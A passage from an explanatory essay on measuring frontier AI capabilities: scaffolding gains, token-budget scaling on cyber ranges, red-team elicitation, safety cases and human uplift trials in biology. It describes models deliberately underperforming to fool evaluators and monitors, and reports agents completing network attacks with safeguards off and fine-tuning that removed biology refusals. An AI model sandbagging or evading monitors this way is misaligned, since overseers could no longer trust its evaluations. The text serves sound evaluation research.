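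Later work has used the measure without settling these problems. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that researchers express progress in training software similarly, by how much less compute a model needs to reach a given level. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post on Epoch AI's site, Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago's XLab measured such gains by adding several training innovations to a scaled-down version of the early language model GPT-2. They wanted to test whether the most important innovations help only at large scale, having concluded from a review of earlier work that some do, while others, such as layer normalization, had already helped the much smaller networks of 2016. Davidson and colleagues had warned that enhancements may behave the same way, so a gain measured on a small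 model may not hold for a large one. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to project how such gains build up over time, with a good deal of acknowledged guesswork.

The baseline for measuring enhancements has also changed. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues counted telling a model to think "step by step" as an enhancement, one that improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than nine times the training compute. Developers now train models to reason this way by default, so it is part of the unaided model.

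### Where the system ends, and on what date

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, built a scaffold called Project Naptime to help language models reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt success rate on buffer overflows from 5% to 71% without changing the model. Whether this raised the model's maximum depends on whether the scaffold counts as part of the model.

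The scores fit two readings. If the model is its weights alone, Naptime did not change the most it could do. The weights could always have produced 71% given the right inputs, and the earlier 5% was a valid but very low lower bound. If the system also includes its prompts, tools and software, Naptime made it a new system, and the 5% was an accurate result for the old one rather than an underestimate.

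Mahran leaves the choice of boundary to whoever designs the study, but that choice has practical consequences. A developer that reports on the weights should warn readers that a better scaffold could raise the result, while one that reports on the whole system has to test again whenever the tools change.

Neither boundary is precise. A language model's weights do nothing without software that turns text into numbers and chooses each next word from the network's output. A system with unrestricted tools can include a stronger model, which again puts its maximum close to 100%, so a claim about a system's maximum needs to list which tools count as part of the system.

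It also needs a date. If $A$ includes procedures that nobody has invented yet, the maximum never changes, but nobody can know what it is. The alternative is to count only the procedures that people know how to run at time $t$, which gives a set $A_t$. Known methods accumulate, so for a later time $t'$ it is generally true that

$$A_t \subseteq A_{t'} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad C(A_t) \le C(A_{t'})$$

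On this reading, the maximum rises over time even if nobody changes the weights. Davidson and colleagues advise treating measurements of dangerous capabilities as lower bounds because later enhancements may increase those capabilities.

A valid success from 2024 is still a lower bound today, as long as people can still run the procedure and use any service it relied on. A failure from 2024 shows only that the methods available then didn't work. Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might depend less on scaffolds because developers would train them directly to work as agents, though they called this very uncertain. Developers have since trained models that way, so improvements as large as Naptime's may be rarer now, but another is still possible.

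### Can a test show that the maximum is low?

After fixing the boundary and the date, testers still want to know whether a poor score means that the maximum is low. Mahran approaches this question with a theory of what an evaluator can tell apart.

The theory describes the evaluator and the model in the same way. Each sorts inputs into groups and can't distinguish the inputs within a group. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. Let $P(s)$ be the group to which an agent assigns input $s$, and let $E$ be the rule that turns groups into replies. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's behaviour has the form

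$$\beta(s) = E(P(s))$$

An agent must therefore give the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

In Mahran's worked example, an evaluator marks mathematics solutions by looking only at the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible solutions, which the evaluator sees as ten pairs. The evaluator sends the model a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer. A model that misreads 8 as 3 replies identically to both, so it must fail on one of them, and an evaluator who tries both will catch it. Another model can tell valid reasoning from flawed but answers as if it couldn't. Its replies are identical to those of a model that really can't, so the evaluator has no way to distinguish the two.

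Mahran calls the procedure in that example the echo test. The evaluator accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from the input, so a model can pass on every input only if it draws every distinction that the evaluator draws. Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator can mark can certify more than this about the model's ability to tell inputs apart. A pass therefore shows that the model can draw at least as many distinctions as the evaluator, though it may be able to draw far more.

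A failed test shows the limit of a model's ability only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. A model that fails on purpose can produce exactly the same evidence as one that can't pass. If it imitates a weaker model perfectly, no evaluator who sees only its behaviour can detect this. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that it cooperated. Treating failure as a sign of concealment doesn't help, because under exhaustive testing that rule would flag every model that is genuinely weak and miss the one that imitates a weaker model perfectly.

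Barnett and Thiergart traced the lack of an upper bound to elicitation, since testers can't know that they have tried hard enough. In Mahran's theory, only a more discerning evaluator can raise the lower bound, and trying harder with the model doesn't. Such an evaluator may also catch an imperfect imitation.

The result on concealment is close to a truism, since two systems that behave identically can't be told apart by their behaviour. Its practical importance depends on whether real models can imitate weaker ones that well. The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, but not that a model could work out which ones to give. Mahran cites experiments by Li and colleagues (2025), who told models to underperform without letting a monitor notice. The monitor, which read the models' reasoning and answers, approved only 16–36% of the successful attempts to underperform. That was still far more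 than the 2–6% it approved when the models didn't know about the monitor.

Mahran's guarantee that a weak model will be caught also depends on the evaluator testing every relevant input, which is impossible in practice. If testers never try both an 8 and a 3, they won't notice the misreading. A model that can't tell two inputs apart but replies at random may also pass on both by luck, with a probability of at most one in four. Testing the pair five times reduces that to less than one in a thousand.

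The theory's most important limit is that it concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input back passes the echo test perfectly but can't exploit anything. Similarly, a model must distinguish vulnerable code from safe code to succeed at tasks that depend on the difference, but it may do that and still not know how to attack. Mahran's theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the ability to tell inputs apart, and evidence of hacking skill has to come from successful hacking. The lack of an upper bound also applies to skills, because a capable model could in principle behave exactly like an incapable one.

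These results apply to a model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning the model or adding noise to its weights can expose abilities that no behavioural test of the original would reveal. In Mahran's terms, however, changing the weights also produces a different agent. Testers can therefore use these methods to reveal an uncooperative model's abilities only if they count the new agent's successes as the original model's, which they can't do if they define the model by its exact weights.

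## What could an attacker with limited access, compute and time get from the model?

To find a model's maximum capability, testers have to decide which successes count as the model's own. They don't have to decide this when they estimate what an attacker could do, because anything the attacker can achieve by retraining the model, giving it better tools or handing the hard part of the job to a second model counts. But they do have to describe the attacker, which includes specifying $F$, the set of procedures open to that attacker.

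### The parts of an attacker's capability

An attacker's options depend heavily on how they can access the model. In a chat window, they can only type requests and read replies. A programming interface (API) lets them build the model into their own software, which can call it thousands of times and give it tools. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further without having a copy of it. Someone with the model's weights can do all of this on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access.

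Attackers need compute to train the model further and to process tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They can use only the methods they have the skill to carry out, and can try only as many as they have time for. Some attackers also hold private data, such as a list of unpublished software flaws. Being able to check answers also improves an attacker's chances. In the earlier example, someone with ten tries had a 65% chance of success if they could recognise a correct answer, and a 10% chance if they couldn't.

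Attackers also differ in how many failures they can afford. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that keep a memory of earlier attempts. A copy of a program on the attacker's own machine starts afresh each time, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $s$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of alerting the defenders and ending the attack. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

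$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,d}$$

If $s$ is 10%, this is 100% when no failure raises the alarm, about 36% when one in five does, and 10% when every failure does.

Write $r$ for an attacker's whole list of resources. Having more of something never takes a procedure away, so if another attacker's list $r'$ is at least as good in every part, then

$$F(r) \subseteq F(r') \quad\text{and therefore}\quad C(F(r)) \le C(F(r'))$$

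The testers' score is a lower bound for every attacker who has at least as much access, compute, time and every other resource as they had. If the testers used a version of the model that never refuses and the attacker has the ordinary one, the score may not be a lower bound for that attacker, even one with a thousand times the testers' compute.

### What 36 dollars of computing bought

Wei and colleagues studied how far an attacker could improve an AI hacking agent with eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36 to rent. They ran an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, in an existing scaffold. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises from a high-school competition, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers dropped ten exercises as unsolvable, kept 54 for development and used the other 36 for testing. The agent solved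 58% of the test exercises with one try at each and at most 20 rounds of interaction.

The imaginary attacker could use the eight hours in five ways: run the agent again, let each run go on for longer, have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, train the model on its own successes, or have it redesign the scaffold's workflow. Wei and colleagues allowed no outside help, such as human hints or a stronger model to learn from. Rewriting the prompt was the most effective method, raising the score by more than 40% of its starting value, to above 81%.

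Part of that gain comes from a change of metric. The 58% is for a single try, while the improved figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several tries worked. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can reset the target and learns at once when a try has succeeded, as hackers often do. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks, which uses more of the budget. One such method, training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, improved its results on the test exercises, but training for twice as long made its answers less varied and lowered its success rate over many tries.

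For this attacker, 58% was a valid but loose lower bound. Published evaluations of the time had the same weakness. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven of them, including those in OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some repeated their runs or made them longer, but none let the model improve its prompt, its training or its workflow.

The experiment used 36 easy exercises and a model that is now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to today's models or to harder targets. Not everyone with 36 dollars could run the procedure, because someone has to write the software for the improvement loop. Wei and colleagues argue that less sophisticated attackers could still benefit, because the methods don't depend on expert knowledge of hacking. They also published their code, which makes the procedure available to people who couldn't have written the software themselves.

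### Scores at different token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has varied the token budget on harder tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60.

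AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If $V(b)$ is the success rate with $b$ tokens, then

$$V(b) \approx V(b_0) + \beta \log_2\frac{b}{b_0}$$

where $\beta$ is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so $\beta$ is about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, an attacker with 500 million tokens would succeed about 48% of the time, and at the prices AISI paid, each try would cost less than 600 dollars. The trend has to end somewhere, because no success rate can pass 100%, but the test can't show where if the curve is still rising at the limit.

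METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that a score at one fixed level of spending isn't a satisfactory measure if returns to spending don't level off. In that case, it says, testers should also report how much extra spending adds to the score. Where the score grows as a power of the budget, they only need to add the exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, for instance, doubling the budget multiplies the score by $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23. Anyone who knows roughly what an attacker can spend could then estimate the score at that budget.

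McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which using more tokens stops raising scores. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving when the budget ran out. The test was lenient, as a model counted as still improving if its score was rising by one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. They note that high budgets help show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while low budgets help show what people with few resources could achieve. Readers often can't tell which kind of attacker a published score fits, since 42 of the 61 sources they checked for details of benchmark set-ups did not include a token limit.

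A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks, which are often the most worrying. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any AI agent had needed for a task with the time a human would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. According to The Decoder's summary, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

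Results from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, show how much a low token limit can understate what a model can do. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model that AISI tested had solved the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 2.5 million, all of them would have scored zero for complete attacks.

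AISI does cap a separate set of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do, and it expects performance on the ranges to improve beyond 100 million tokens as well. McFadyen and colleagues found mixed evidence for that expectation. Three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit, but Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score and the oldest model at a low one.

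The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about 85 dollars for Claude Opus 4.6, 46 dollars for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could buy about 71 with DeepSeek. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding, and it got less far than the other two models on this range. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

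### A red team as a stand-in for the attacker

All these results can serve as lower bounds for attackers who could have done the same. For an upper bound, Barnett and Thiergart suggested getting more out of the model than any attacker could. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an organisation that works on AI safety, calls this human-bounding elicitation. The developer hires a red team, a group who play the part of the attacker, and lets them prompt, equip and train the model as best they can. If the team is at least as capable as the attacker it stands in for, its result bounds the attacker's. (The post treats models that might behave dangerously on their own as a separate and harder problem.)

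The argument has a gap because a red team that can do everything the attacker can may still report a lower score than the attacker could reach. Let $R$ be the set of procedures open to the red team, and suppose it contains everything the attacker could do. Then $C(F) \le C(R)$. But the team reports the result of one procedure, $V(e)$, which is also at most $C(R)$ and could be less than $C(F)$. To rule this out, the team must also find a procedure at least as good as the attacker's best.

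Suppose some trick would greatly improve the model's performance, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it in a week's work. A hundred testers working for two weeks have about an 18% chance of finding it. Five thousand hobbyists working for one week have a chance of more than 99%, even if each is no more skilled than a tester. The number of people and the hours they work therefore matter as well as their skill. Redwood Research describes the judgement as a comparison of labour and skills.

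A red team can probably get at least as much from the model as a lone terrorist could. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would likely outnumber the lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. If hobbyists publish a better method, the team can use it too, but it has to repeat its tests when that happens. The team also needs a generous budget, since almost any terrorist could afford Wei and colleagues' 36 dollars.

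A criminal group's resources are harder for evaluators to match. Wei and colleagues estimate that ransomware, software that locks up victims' data until they pay, brings in over a billion dollars a year. A group with a small share of that could buy more tokens than most evaluations allow. A developer or government can afford to spend as much, but has to choose to, and may lack the group's experience with particular kinds of target.

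Testers can't compare their own resources with a state's. A state may employ more specialists than any red team, and it has strong reasons to keep its methods and data secret.

Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the whole community of machine-learning researchers, whose methods might improve radically after a release. It suggests forecasting these improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests works well while the model is on the developer's own secure servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, even if a new test shows that the model has become dangerous.

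### An attacker with a budget of millions

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to publish. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether hostile users could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues took the role of the hostile user, whom they assumed to have technical expertise, a computing budget in the millions, and the ability to run large-scale reinforcement learning and collect specialist data.

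In biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from a mix of public and private datasets. Before this training, the model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Afterwards it scored above the human expert benchmark of 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have reported a lower bound of zero, which is correct but uninformative. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself and did worse on the other three.

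Training achieved little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag exercises and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Any improvement on that test was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. Three other methods, including training on a stronger model's solutions, each added no more than four percentage points. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early.

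OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area, even after this training. The trained model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High", so the conclusion could hold even if an attacker found a somewhat better procedure. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their scaffold was simple, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A well-funded attacker might do better on any of these.

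The result also covers only the methods available in August 2025, while anyone who downloaded the weights then can apply methods developed later. This makes the relevant attacker less like the one Wallace and colleagues described and more like the open research community, which Redwood Research thinks no red team can stand in for.

### When each side has advantages

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberate route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took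 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower confidence limit on its true success rate is 78%.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to the internal systems than AISI had intended. Other test conditions may have limited the models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that it ran all the tests without an internet connection. Nobody steered the models during the attack, and AISI says that human steering, a better scaffold or a bigger budget could each improve the results.

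AISI describes these results as the models' minimum capabilities. That description is accurate for someone who has the models without safeguards and starts from a similar position in a similar network. For a customer of the public version, who must get past refusals and monitoring, 78% may be far too high. A skilled person working with GPT-5.6 Sol over an internet connection might have succeeded where the model failed alone, so its failures are not an upper limit on what attackers could do with it.

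Safeguards can change which model is more useful to an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one attack in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. But the testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, which the public versions keep. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. An ordinary user with the same software and budget could therefore expect to reach step 17 with Kimi K3, but nobody has shown that the same user could get as far with the public American models.

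McFadyen and colleagues' experiments outside cybersecurity suggest that it is hard to guess which side's advantages matter more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points if they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points if they didn't. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When models weren't told whether their answers were right, raising the budget from its usual level to the experiment's limit added about 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11 on FrontierMath.

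Suppose the testers have feedback but few tokens, and the attacker has many tokens but no feedback. The testers' score might well overstate what this attacker could achieve on Humanity's Last Exam and understate it on FrontierMath. This comparison is rough, because feedback helps testers less when they have few tokens for further tries, and because even without feedback, the model got credit if any of its submitted answers was correct.

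The table lists the advantages that either side may have. Which of them apply depends on the test and on the attacker.

| | Evaluators may have | Attackers may have |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A version that never refuses | An internet connection, and several models to combine |
| Compute | A developer's own training systems | More tokens than the test allowed |
| Skill | Professional hackers, biologists and machine-learning engineers | Long experience with one kind of target |
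| Time | Access before release | Years with the weights, and methods invented meanwhile |
| Private data | Training material from hired experts | Unpublished software flaws |
| Checking | An answer key | A target that reveals when an attack has worked |
| Failures | A fresh copy of the network for every run | Many targets, of which one may be enough |
| Starting point | A position inside the network | An employee's login |

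The testers and the attacker usually each have something the other lacks. In that case, the score alone is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the attacker's capability, and establishing either bound requires a further argument.

### The argument in a safety case

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) propose a safety case template for cybersecurity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The template uses an inability argument, which is an argument that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards.

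In one example, the risk model specifies an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. A person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". It chooses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. It then sets thresholds by measuring how well people at each level do using only internet search. If the model, or a person using it, scores below the apprentice threshold, the developer concludes that the model can't give the attacker the help described in the risk model.

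A low score supports that conclusion only if the testers tried hard enough, and Goemans and colleagues say that the effort required depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, they ask testers to use the best available methods, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Testers should keep refining these methods on development tasks until returns diminish, and should follow public leaderboards to see what others have achieved with similar models. In the notation used here, the testers are trying to raise $V(e)$ to $C(F)$ for the attacker in question.

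They also propose that a developer start with the risk models that require the least ability, because a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if the attacker is the same in both cases, but weaker if the attacker changes too. Suppose the model fails the simple exercises when testers make only a modest effort, suited to a novice. A state that fine-tuned the same model on its own data might get it to pass those exercises and much harder ones. To assess what the state could do, the testers would have to repeat even the simple exercises with the stronger methods.

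The argument no longer works for the strongest models. An inability case assumes that the model has no safeguards, and AISI ran Zero Energy under that condition. A developer could hardly claim inability for a model that broke into a hardened network in all twelve attempts. The template is still usable for weaker models, including some with open weights.

Goemans and colleagues include the remaining doubts in the safety case as "defeaters", or ways it could fail. Some people who discover better elicitation methods have reasons not to publish them, so the leaderboards are incomplete. States in particular may hold high-quality data that the testers can't get, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on better examples can make a model better at hacking, so if the model still fails after the testers' own fine-tuning, that is weaker evidence about what a state could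 do with it.

Their remedy in both cases is to set the thresholds conservatively, so that a model could improve somewhat in an attacker's hands and still not be dangerous. Choosing that margin requires some idea of how large the improvement might be, and public methods have produced very different gains. Wei and colleagues got a large gain for 36 dollars, and Project Naptime got one from its scaffold, but Wallace and colleagues got almost none from training gpt-oss on hacking exercises. A margin wide enough to cover a gain as large as Naptime's would put the threshold so low that hardly any useful model could stay under it. There are no public figures for the gains from a state's private data, and the people who could measure them are the attackers the margin is meant to guard against.

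## Do people get as much from a model as the tests do?

In the safety case template that Goemans and colleagues proposed, a developer may test either the model alone or a person using it. Testing the model alone is much easier, and most of the scores discussed so far come from such tests. A developer that relies on such a score needs to know whether it is a lower bound on what people would achieve with the same model.

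If the task is a written question, a person can paste it into the model and submit the reply, as the testers did. The model's score is therefore a lower bound on what that person could score, but not on what they would score, because people often do something else. In most real work, nobody has written down a question to paste in.

### Where performance is lost and gained

Consider someone who wants help with a failing laboratory experiment. They have to ask about the right problem, mention the facts that bear on it, recognise a correct answer when they see one, and carry it out by hand. Suppose the model answers 90% of well-posed questions correctly, and the person gets each of those four steps right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and there is only one attempt, the chance of success is

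$$0.9 \times 0.8^4 \approx 37\%$$

The person may also add something. They can look at the experiment, consult sources the model hasn't seen, compare several models or reject an answer that makes no sense. Let $m$ be the chance that the model alone is right, $k$ the chance that the user keeps a right answer, and $g$ the chance that the user gets to the right answer when the model is wrong. The user's success rate is then

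$$mk + (1-m)g$$

This is higher than $m$ only if $(1-m)g > m(1-k)$. For example, a user who keeps 70% of right answers and corrects 20% of wrong ones will do better than the model alone if it scores below 40%, and worse if it scores above that. As models improve, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to reject, so a user who once raised a model's score may later lower it.

### Medical advice

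Medicine offers a harmless example of people doing worse with models than the models do alone. In an Oxford-led study, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how 1,298 members of the public handled ten medical scenarios. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, participants who used language models were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate next step and worse at identifying the relevant medical conditions, although the three models did well alone. Bean and colleagues traced the problem to incomplete exchanges of information and to users' difficulty using the models' suggestions.

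The scenarios were simulated, and real patients might take more care. But the task needed no manual skill, so a lack of it can't explain the result.

The problem also affects people who have the relevant knowledge. The same summary describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians, who should have known which facts to mention and how to judge a diagnosis. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model performed strongly alone. A trial this small could miss a modest benefit.

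### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten of the 57 participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked in one condition, usually on a single coding task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

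The models helped novices a great deal. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or nearly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

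Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time.

Yet the novices often did worse than the models would have done without them:

| Test | Models alone | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 25.3% |
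| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1% (average model) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | 27.8% |

Users added most where the models were weakest, roughly as the formula suggests, but no single pair of values for $k$ and $g$ fits all four rows. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may not reflect human judgement. The novices could search the web, compare several models and use an AI tool that writes research reports, while the models alone answered a single prompt. A few participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

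Part of the loss probably came from users rejecting good advice. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most novices (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. When they were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

On one task, a virus design problem, novices scored 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had given every participant the paper that described the method, and they suspect this left the models little to add. Uplift therefore depends on what the comparison group already has, which a score for the model alone doesn't measure.

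### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Making a virus takes physical laboratory work as well as the ability to answer questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with that work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Both groups received four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

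Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

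The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI looks more helpful on the individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

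The obvious explanation for the small effect is that novices lacked manual skill. A later analysis of their conversations and notebooks found that many had gone wrong before that mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, followed the 77 people in the AI group through the DNA assembly task. Sixty asked for materials, 33 used the right DNA fragments in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. So 48 of the 65 who failed had dropped out or gone wrong before the hands-on assembly could have worked. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. (Some of the others might have failed at the bench too, even with the right plan.)

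The models caused many of these errors. They often gave wrong advice on choosing fragments and responded poorly to badly written prompts. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice could miss mistakes that an expert might have noticed, and spend days in the laboratory on a plan that could not work.

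The participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use of the same kind might not have helped. METR (2026), a post by one of the researchers who ran the trial, says such trials measure the model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. The post argues that these trials may understate real-world effects, because users take time to learn and outside developers take months to build helpful tools.

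Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 1.8% on the success rate that similar novices could achieve with these models in this laboratory. The trial provides no upper limit on what better users could have achieved.

AISI's own studies reached a more worrying conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These results are compatible with those of the trial by Hong and colleagues, since writing a workable protocol is only one step towards carrying it out, and some novices succeeded in that trial too. It is still unclear how many of the successful novices needed the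 model.

### A study designed for a threshold decision

A developer has to use results like these to decide on safeguards. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights propose setting the terms of that decision before the study begins. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They define a non-expert by a minimum and a maximum level of training. For the biological part, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The baseline is what such people can do with ordinary internet search.

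Participants in three groups write attack plans for a set scenario. The first group writes a plan without the model on one day and revises it with the model on another. The second group never has the model, and the third has it from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with all the plans written without the model shows how much the model helps people who start from scratch. Comparing the first group's original and revised plans shows how much it helps people who already have a plan.

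Experts then rate the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones involved the model. Uplift counts as "material" if, on at least one measure, both comparisons show a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the measure's range. The significance test is stricter than usual because the researchers check many measures. An overall finding of uplift requires the study to pass further tests, including one for expert-level instructions and one for the plans' likelihood of success.

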